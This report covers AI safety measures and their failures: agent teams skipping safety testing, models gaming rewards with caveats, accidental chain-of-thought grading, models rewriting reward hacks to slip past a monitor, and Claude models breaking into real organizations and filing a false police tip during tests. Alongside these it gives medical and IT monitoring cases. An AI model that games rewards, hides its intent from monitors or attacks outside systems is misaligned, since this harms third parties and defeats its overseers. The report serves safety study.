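AI agents can also leave checks to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine built from the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to write software that decides whether to treat or discharge intensive-care patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to make it catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No software could do both, so the agents had to choose.

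The teams generally chose less safely. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about five for the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other four models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on another task.

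Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, so they less often discovered that it would miss sick patients, and they were less likely to fix the problem when they found it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only four points higher after the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. On the news task, these behaviors explained the gap consistently for only one model.

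Another AI model labeled the behaviors for this analysis, and the researchers told it how each run had turned out. That information could have influenced its labels, even though the model had to support each one with a quotation from the transcript.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried assigning a reviewer to each coder, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to focus on safety. None of these closed the gap on the sepsis task, and neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system.

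The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the whole system's safety requirements and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, both steps together raised the teams' average score by 32 points, compared with 26 for the lead alone and 15 for the document alone. On the news task, the combination brought teams to within a few points of single agents for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, where a gap of eight points remained.

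Teams with a safety lead tested their software more and fixed more problems, whereas the document hardly changed how often agents tested and probably just made them more cautious. Caution improves the score on this task because software can catch more sepsis by treating more patients, though this costs more.

In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals. For Claude Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's. All the agents in the study were Claude models, so other companies' agents may respond differently. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, but their explanation draws on research about people, including experiments in which bystanders to an emergency failed to help.

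## Does a safety measure still work once people or models are rewarded for it?

One way to keep people careful is to measure how well they follow a safe practice and reward them for it. But a measure usually stands in for something harder to observe, and people may find ways to raise their score that make nobody safer. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It applies to AI models too, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score.

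### Antibiotics within four hours

In 2004 the US agency that runs Medicare cut its target time for giving pneumonia patients their first antibiotic from eight hours after arrival to four, according to NEJM Clinician. Hospitals' results were public, so a slow emergency department could damage its hospital's reputation.

Some evidence supported the target. The review *Biomarkers in Pneumonia* cites research in which patients who waited more than four hours were more likely to die. But patients whose pneumonia is hard to recognize may also be sicker to begin with, so the delay may not have caused all the extra deaths.

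The measure was the share of pneumonia patients who got an antibiotic within four hours. Heart failure or a blood clot in the lung can look like pneumonia, and telling them apart takes time. Suppose 100 patients arrive with a cough and trouble breathing, and 60 of them have pneumonia. Doctors who wait for test results might treat 40 of the 60 in time, for a score of 67%. If they instead give everyone an antibiotic on arrival, they score 100%, because the measure doesn't count the 40 patients without pneumonia who got a drug they didn't need.

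Physicians at St. John Hospital & Medical Center looked for this effect by comparing patients from 2003 and 2005. The table gives the figures Kanwar presented at a conference, as reported by the medical news site MDedge.

| | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic within four hours | 54% | 66% |
| Blood culture taken before the antibiotic | 47% | 70% |
| Pneumonia as the final diagnosis | 76% | 59% |

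Doctors became faster, and they more often took the blood sample that can identify the bacterium. But the share of patients who turned out not to have pneumonia rose from about 24% to 41%, and average antibiotic use per patient also increased. *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) found no significant difference in deaths and warned against tying hospitals' payments to the four-hour target.

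*Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) made a similar comparison at a community hospital, with 255 patients from before the change and 293 from after it. O'Reilly (2008) reports that doctors became 39% more likely to misdiagnose patients as having pneumonia. Both comparisons were before-and-after, but they agree, so the target probably added errors.

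Weaker evidence comes from a small study at Tufts-New England Medical Center. Patient Care Online reports that fewer than half of the patients treated there for suspected pneumonia left the hospital with that diagnosis. The report gives no earlier figure for comparison, and some misdiagnosis happens without any deadline. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* (2024) found that 12% of 17,290 patients treated for pneumonia in Michigan had been wrongly diagnosed. Those who took a full course of antibiotics had more side effects, so needless prescriptions can cause harm.

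Emergency physicians objected that some patients can't be diagnosed in time to meet the target. HCPLive quotes Jesse Pines, who argued that doctors can't reasonably be expected to diagnose pneumonia within four hours in patients who can't describe their symptoms or have unusual ones. Doctors could meet the deadline for those patients only by guessing.

### A reward for honesty

Anthropic had a similar problem in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model kept piling on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty, according to the August account in which Anthropic also describes its overloaded review queue.

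A grader can reasonably reward caveats, because honest answers often need them. But a model can add caveats even when it has no real doubt. If every answer comes with several, users can't tell which ones matter and may stop reading them, as doctors do with irrelevant drug alerts. If a user then missed a serious warning, the excess caveats would have facilitated the error.

The model also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It had learned to do this on other tasks whose prompts did mention one. Anthropic went back to a version of the model saved before it learned these behaviors, discarding three days of training, and changed the tasks so that the model would not learn the behaviors again. Anthropic doesn't report how often either behavior appeared.

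Learning to game a score can also lead to worse behavior elsewhere. To test this, Anthropic trained another model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited or that quality reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, it tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the original model nor several public Claude models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary training, because all 80 environments were flawed, compared with just over a tenth of those in Anthropic's production mix that spring.

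### Why developers try not to grade reasoning

Guan and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) that a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought generally catches more than one that sees only its actions. But Baker and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that strongly penalizing a model in training whenever its reasoning reveals a plan to cheat can produce a model that still cheats but no longer reveals its intent. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms, and developers could mistake the drop for better behavior.

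OpenAI therefore recommended against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of its most capable models, in a passage that TheZvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several laboratories, called monitoring models' reasoning promising but fragile and urged developers to consider how their training decisions might affect it.

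Rewards carry the same risk as penalties. If a grader gives higher marks to reasoning that sounds careful, a model may learn to write that way whether or not it then acts carefully.

### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic tries to avoid training on chains of thought but has done so by accident. According to its April 2026 risk update, a technical error gave reward code access to Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic traced such leaks to several misconfigurations in its training software, and the leaks were one reason for its April freeze on changes to training environments.

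*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes an earlier error of this kind that exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples. Redwood speculated that many teams had been building environments and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake.

Redwood estimated that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs contained reasoning, such a sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. The earlier error would have been much harder to catch, because the same sample would have had at most about a 1% chance of including an affected input.

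Redwood also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. Soon afterward, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had built a system to detect training on chains of thought, and when it ran the system on past training, it found that some of its AI graders had been able to read the reasoning of the models they were scoring. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

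### Did the accidents do damage?

OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had little effect. It shared a draft of its findings with outside researchers, and their review, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, assesses the evidence.

OpenAI first checked whether seeing the reasoning had changed the graders' scores. Graders with and without access agreed about as often as two graders without access that had slightly different prompts. OpenAI then used the metric from Guan and colleagues to track how easily a monitor can learn about a model's behavior from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

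Redwood's reviewer wrote that this removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had raised. But both checks could have missed a small effect. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score each time. That would be about 15 attempts per million overall, too few to show up in a comparison of average scores. The model might still learn to stop mentioning the desire, and the monitorability score might not change either, because the rest of the reasoning would look the same.

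The reviewer put the chance of something like this at roughly 3%. If it happened, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a plan to take a harmful action. Developers would be more likely to lose evidence about the model's goals, which they would want before training its successors partly on its outputs.

OpenAI also deliberately graded reasoning in experiments, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. In all but one experiment, the grading affected more samples than it had in any released model. This is good evidence about the properties OpenAI measured, but grading could have a larger effect on whether a model mentions bad intentions.

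Anthropic is less certain about its own accident, but finds it plausible that the exposure had some effect on Mythos Preview's ability to reason without showing its work or to keep secrets. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. Greenblatt thinks the models don't distinguish sharply between private reasoning and public answers, so training on the answers also changes the reasoning.

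### When the grader sees only the answer

A badly designed reward can make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor, even if graders never see that reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on three tasks. In one, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned the reward. In a coding task, the model earned the reward by passing some tests and failing at least one. For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards that matched the instructions.

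With the flawed rewards, the models cheated in 87% of cases on average, versus 5% in the comparison group. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating. On the word-limit task, models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long.

The monitor received the instructions and the reasoning but not the answer. A program that counted words would have caught every overlong answer, so the result matters most for cheating that isn't visible in the output. The rewards also consistently contradicted the instructions, whereas a real training run mixes sound tasks with flawed ones.

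Yan and Hewitt then tried a remedy that didn't require knowing the flaw in advance. They had another model look at answers with different rewards, infer what the reward favored, and describe it. When they added this description to the training prompt, the models began to mention the rewarded behavior in their reasoning. Monitorability improved by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the metric.

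Newer models may be harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to grading. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes help models reason without writing anything down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. A model's written reasoning could therefore become less useful for monitoring even if the developer never lets a grader see it.

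### Keeping some measures out of training

Anthropic's main defense is to keep some of its checks out of training. When an audit or a monitor reveals a problem, staff build a simple separate test that reproduces it and use that test to develop a fix. They train the model on a third set of data and hold back the original audit to check whether the fix works more broadly.

For example, Anthropic wanted to reduce unnecessary refusals of requests for help with AI safety research. It found that some stylistic features of prompts triggered the refusals, and it corrected an imbalance in the training data without training on any safety research requests. If a model then refuses fewer of those requests, it hasn't simply memorized the right answers.

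Information can still leak from the reserved checks because staff act on what they find. Suppose a team makes 20 equally safe versions of a model, runs a noisy audit on each, and keeps the one with the best score. If the noise is normally distributed, that score will overstate the version's safety by about 1.9 standard deviations on average. Anthropic acknowledges that repeatedly adjusting a model in response to an evaluation can have much the same effect as training on it. It tries to limit this by looking for root causes before making changes. It has deliberately left some problems unfixed, including whistleblowing by the model, because it had not studied the causes well enough. Protecting a measure can therefore leave a known fault in place for longer.

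Monitors need similar protection. After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to its evaluations. The classifier blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. In training, a model could lose its reward if the classifier ended its task, which might teach it to evade the classifier instead of staying inside the environment. Anthropic says it modified the training version so that models have no incentive to evade it, but hasn't explained how.

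In a test of its training monitor, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of known reward hacks so that the monitor would be less likely to flag them. A single attempt never brought a hack below the threshold for a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks fell below it. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train models against this monitor. The result suggests that such training could make the monitor less effective, which is a reason to keep avoiding it.

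*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that trains the reasoning directly. It adds a training stage that rewards mutual information between the model's reasoning and its answer, which is how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. This stage uses no monitor, so the model can't earn a reward by fooling one. Monitorability improved in all three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor.

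Models could learn to game this reward too, by repeating the answer in advance in their reasoning. Such reasoning would predict the answer well but reveal little about the model's motives. In the study, monitors also became better at predicting unsafe responses, which the reward did not directly measure. That is some evidence against this kind of gaming, though a frontier model under stronger pressure might behave differently.

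Publishing results can also create a target, as it did for emergency departments. Davies and Bearman (*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026) want developers to report five indicators, including how readable a model's reasoning is and how much misconduct escapes the monitor. They hope publishing these figures will make developers reluctant to let monitorability decline. But OpenAI disclosed a substantial decline in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra and released the model anyway, so publicity alone may not be enough.

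Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, partly to reduce gaming. This makes it harder to train a model for one known test, but it lets a developer choose whichever test makes its model look best. They recommend that outside evaluators with deeper access to the models repeat their audit, which would give developers less control over which test is used.

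## Can safety tests and monitoring software do damage themselves?

A model that games a test leaves its developer with a misleading score. Several safety tests did more direct damage in 2026, when models being tested for hacking skills got into the computers of organizations not involved in the tests. Monitoring software can also do damage by failing silently or by shutting down the systems it protects.

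### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic looked for similar cases in 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three incidents in which a model got into a real organization's systems.

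All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Neither company knew about the open connection.

In the first incident, Irregular's fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it before the registry removed it. One of those systems leaked credentials that let the model into a security company's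 systems. In the third incident, an unreleased research model got into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because these tests measure what a model can do without them. When Anthropic later ran the three transcripts through Fable 5's filters, the filters triggered near the beginning of each, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. The filters would therefore have stopped the tests as well as the break-ins.

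Live monitoring would have been easier to combine with testing. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterward. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and the two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. When Anthropic started a review on July 23, it identified all three incidents by the next day.

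These are unusually clear facilitated errors. To show that prescribing software adds mistakes, researchers have to estimate what doctors would have done on paper. They don't need such an estimate here, because the models would not have attacked these organizations without the tests.

The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and in many of them it may never have done so. The rate of attacks on outsiders could therefore be higher among runs in which a model has an open connection.

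### A fourth incident and a second explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behavior matches what people intend). Anthropic had told the models in the prompt there was no internet, so they could arguably mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

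On September 9, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and revised this explanation. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and could no longer complete the exercise. It tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software kept the abort command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also kept looking for a solution, got into an outside party's system and read one person's private information. A working abort command would probably have prevented this.

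In its revised explanation, Anthropic also blamed the models for biased reasoning and recklessness. It found that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It wrote that in July it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

Mythos 5 provided the strongest evidence of bias. During the incident, its reasoning clearly identified a result as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of cases. When Anthropic showed the same results one at a time to other copies of the model, the copies classified 79% as coming from real systems. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the copies were asked directly whether each result was real, while the original model's reasoning did not address this in 27% of cases. But in the other 72%, its reasoning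 described the real systems as part of a simulation.

Anthropic also edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted the model from different points. In restarts from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real system raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package as planned. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of restarts.

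Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of restarts in which the model accessed the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. A more forceful note from the operator stopped this completely.

The research model's decision to stop was less encouraging than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic restarted the model from that moment, it stopped only about 5% of the time.

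Both explanations have good support. Anthropic thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed, and its experiment with Opus 4.7 suggests that a clearer prompt could have prevented some of the damage. But the setup doesn't explain everything, because some models behave much worse than others in similar conditions. In simulated exercises with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because the models correctly concluded that they were in a simulation.

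Anthropic now thinks it made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle blocks its way. It had trained one version with early forms of these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

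Faults in the set-up matter most to the people running a test. They can close a network connection before the test starts, but they can't rely on an unreleased model to behave well, because that is part of what they are testing.

### Tests with internet access on purpose

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) recounts press reports of similar incidents in May, when Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real organizations. Irregular was running that test too, in an environment that was supposed to be closed, and again a fictional target had the same name as a real company. Google said that the model stopped in all three cases. The similarities suggest that mistakes at one testing company can affect several developers, but Google has published no technical report, so it isn't clear whether the connections were open for the same reason.

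The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left the internet connection open to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It also had the developers' filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

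Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is much higher than in Anthropic's review, partly because every agent in AISI's test could use the internet. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

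AISI's set-up contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them not to use the internet against real people, because testers didn't think models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

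It also had no dedicated live monitor for the evaluation. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28, three days after the misbehavior began. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

A less serious incident took much longer to discover. In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model submitted a tip in which it claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

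According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. That limited the harm, but probably also helped the tip go unnoticed. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

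Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw or worked around restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

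### Changes to the tests

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and wrote rules for outside partners, which it also follows. The table matches the main rules with the faults they address.

| Fault | New rule |
|---|---|
| Nobody had confirmed that the internet connection was closed | Verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed |
| The prompt falsely said that the model had no internet access | State the limit as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet" |
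| The prompt did not say which systems were part of the exercise | List the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries |
| The model could not complete the task | Confirm that the task has a solution |
| Staff reviewed only some transcripts, after the run | Monitor every run live, and end it if the model goes beyond its scope |

Stating a limit as an instruction helps because an instruction still applies when the tester has made a mistake. If the tester tells a model that there is no internet and the model then finds a website, it has reason to conclude that the website is fake. A model told not to use the internet should leave the website alone whether it is real or fake.

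Instructions have limits too. Anthropic tested a reminder telling Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its turns came in between. This is a serious weakness because real runs can last for thousands of actions. However, Anthropic put the reminder into transcripts in which the model was already attacking or about to attack, and an instruction at the start might work better. The police tip shows that a list of prohibited actions can also leave one out.

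Under the rules, partners should also have the model try to escape the test environment before an evaluation begins. This check could go wrong in the same way as the evaluations did, so Anthropic wants partners to supervise it closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sealed environment.

By the time it disclosed the police tip in October, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. AISI is ending default internet access and requiring testers to justify it, and is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks have a solution. These changes probably make some tests less realistic, because a model may recognize imitation websites as part of a test.

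Both organizations argue that testing is still necessary. AISI wrote that it exists to discover this kind of behavior before more capable models are widely deployed. The incidents revealed faults in Mythos 5 that Anthropic had missed in its pre-release audits, and the company has since added similar scenarios to those audits. But in each case people learned about the behavior from security alerts or a later search of the records. A sealed simulation with live monitoring could have shown them much of it without involving strangers.

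### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Monitoring software can fail to warn of a danger and show no error. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a researcher was demonstrating the record system in February 2013 and tried to show a reminder about amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The reminder was supposed to appear when a patient had taken the drug for at least a year without a recent thyroid test, but it didn't appear for several test patients who should have triggered it.

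Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the fault to November 2009, when someone changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099 but nobody updated the reminder, which still looked for code 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients would not have triggered one for a year anyway. The number of reminders therefore fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones, and no sudden drop made the fault obvious. The researchers estimated that the system failed to show 9,774 reminders, or 29% of those expected during the malfunction.

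They then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared over five years. The graphs showed that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires, had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. Someone had apparently added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status by mistake and left them blank, and the software treated a blank condition as one that no child met. Over 850 days, the system failed to show an estimated 176,708 reminders. The number of children affected was much smaller, because the same reminder could appear several times in one visit.

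Even the records of changes to the software were unreliable. The log staff kept by hand showed no change to the lead reminder since 2006. An automatic log showed that the reminder had changed, but because of a fault in that log, the researchers could not reconstruct the changes from it. They had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the changes were. Whoever removed the mistaken conditions in 2011 had not documented that either.

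Two other malfunctions at the same hospital produced too many alerts, and users reported them almost immediately. After a software upgrade, the system showed about 1.24 million reminders in a period when the researchers expected 381,000. It suggested a mammogram and a Pap smear for a healthy two-month-old boy. In the other case, a drug database failed after someone restarted its server, and the software began recommending aspirin or similar drugs for heart patients who were already taking them. This produced nearly 70,000 unnecessary alerts in 19 days.

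The researchers didn't count how many patients missed a test or became ill because of the silent failures. When the thyroid reminder stops, a doctor who has come to rely on it may do worse than if it had never existed, as the Australian medical students did when their prescribing alerts were wrong, though a doctor who would never have ordered the test without it is no worse off. The lead reminder may have been especially misleading because the versions for children aged one, three and four still worked, which gave doctors good reason to think the system was checking.

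Other hospitals have had these problems too. In a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers said that their organizations had experienced at least one malfunction of clinical decision support software, though the sample was not representative. Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says* reports that 62% of the officers blamed software upgrades, 62% blamed changes to codes or data fields, and 41% blamed someone accidentally switching a rule on or off. The officers usually learned of malfunctions from users' reports, which suggests that they missed many that users didn't notice.

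*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reported that similar faults recurred across organizations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) described nine cases, some with unnecessary alerts and others with missing ones. A common cause was that lists meant for drugs that reach the bloodstream also included drugs that don't. Software using such a list could treat a skin cream as a tablet and classify the patient as already getting the treatment.

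An alert can also become wrong when its software hasn't changed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a Mayo Clinic alert that warned when a patient was not under the right isolation precautions. The alert became much more frequent in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the software. An AI monitor could similarly become outdated if a company changed what its agents were allowed to do without updating the monitor's instructions.

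### A search that missed some transcripts

Anthropic's July review also had a silent failure. The company used AI agents to search for transcripts of cybersecurity tests with possible internet access, and the search missed a set of them. As with the thyroid reminder, staff found the fault while doing something else. In August, they were collecting transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator that was going to investigate the incidents. The missing set included the January break-in.

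Anthropic had chosen speed over completeness, publishing its findings a week after starting the review and warning that they reflected its current understanding. The organizations affected by the first three incidents benefited by finding out sooner. But someone who read in July that a review of 141,006 runs had found three incidents could reasonably have concluded that the rest of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were free of incidents. Raftari concludes that an audit's credibility is limited by how much it covers.

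The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but finding four known cases is a weak test of how many unknown ones a search would catch. A search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. The police tip turned up only later in September, perhaps because this search had not covered that run or had been looking for more serious cases.

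A monitor can also miss misconduct in the transcript it reads. Anthropic tested whether a monitor it uses to review internal work after the fact would have caught the first three incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed.

Hiding the reasoning from every monitor wouldn't solve the problem. The same monitor flagged the research model's incident only because the model had noted the harm in its reasoning, and it flagged nothing without that reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that monitors generally catch more misconduct when they can read a model's reasoning, but Mythos 5 shows that a model's excuses can also mislead them. Without an alarm from this monitor, staff could not have told the incident from a harmless exercise.

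### Protective software that shut systems down

Security software for ordinary computers has failed much more visibly. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million machines. Some were in hospitals, where staff who lose their prescribing software must use paper orders, which are slower.

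CrowdStrike explained the fault in a root cause analysis that August. The update contained a detection rule that checked 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so neither tests nor months of use had exposed the mismatch.

CrowdStrike checked updates for faults with a program called the Content Validator. But the validator also assumed there would be 21 inputs, and it approved the update. In its preliminary review, the company listed trust in the validator's checks among its reasons for releasing the update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages, so that a fault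 should show up on a few machines first.

Some of the features that make the software effective also helped make the crash so damaging. The software runs deep inside Windows, where it can detect attacks that ordinary programs can't, and its updates went out quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. Perrow would have called this tight coupling, since the fault spread before anyone could intervene.

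Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, had an outage on November 18, 2025. According to its report, the cause was a file used by its bot detector, which estimates whether a visitor is a person or a program. A change to database permissions put duplicate entries into the file and roughly doubled its size. The larger file exceeded a limit in the software that handles web traffic, and the software failed. Visitors to many websites saw error pages, and most traffic took about three hours to return to normal. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected a large attack, partly because the system kept recovering and failing again as it received good and bad versions of the file.

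The same fault affected customers still using an older version of the software differently. Their sites stayed up, but the detector gave every visitor a score of zero. Sites set to block likely bots would have blocked large numbers of real people. This failure was less visible to Cloudflare because its servers were not returning errors.

### Which failures are hardest to notice

The cases in this section fall into three groups. In a silent failure, a safeguard stops working and the people who rely on it get no warning. In a loud failure, it produces a flood of alarms or visibly breaks the system it protects. In direct harm, the test or safeguard itself damages something, whether or not anyone notices. A case can belong to more than one group. The CrowdStrike crash, for example, was both loud and directly harmful.

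| Incident | Type of failure | How people found out | Time until they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid reminder stops for new patients | Silent | A researcher's demonstration | Over three years |
| Hospital software shows irrelevant reminders | Loud | Complaints from users | Almost none |
| Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | Direct harm | Collecting transcripts for METR | About seven months |
| Haiku 4.5 sends a false police tip | Direct harm | A search of Anthropic's logs | 72 days |
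| Agents in AISI's test target real people | Direct harm | General security monitoring | Three days |
| CrowdStrike's update crashes computers | Loud, direct harm | Customers' computers stopped working | Almost none |

Silent failures are the hardest to notice because a monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report. People complain when they get too many alerts, but a doctor is unlikely to report a reminder that never appeared. The table may understate the difference, since the worst silent failures could still be undiscovered.

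Direct harm can also stay hidden for months when the victims are outsiders, because the testers don't see the damage and the victims don't know about the test. The people who ran AISI's evaluation learned of the misbehavior because a separate security team was watching the network.

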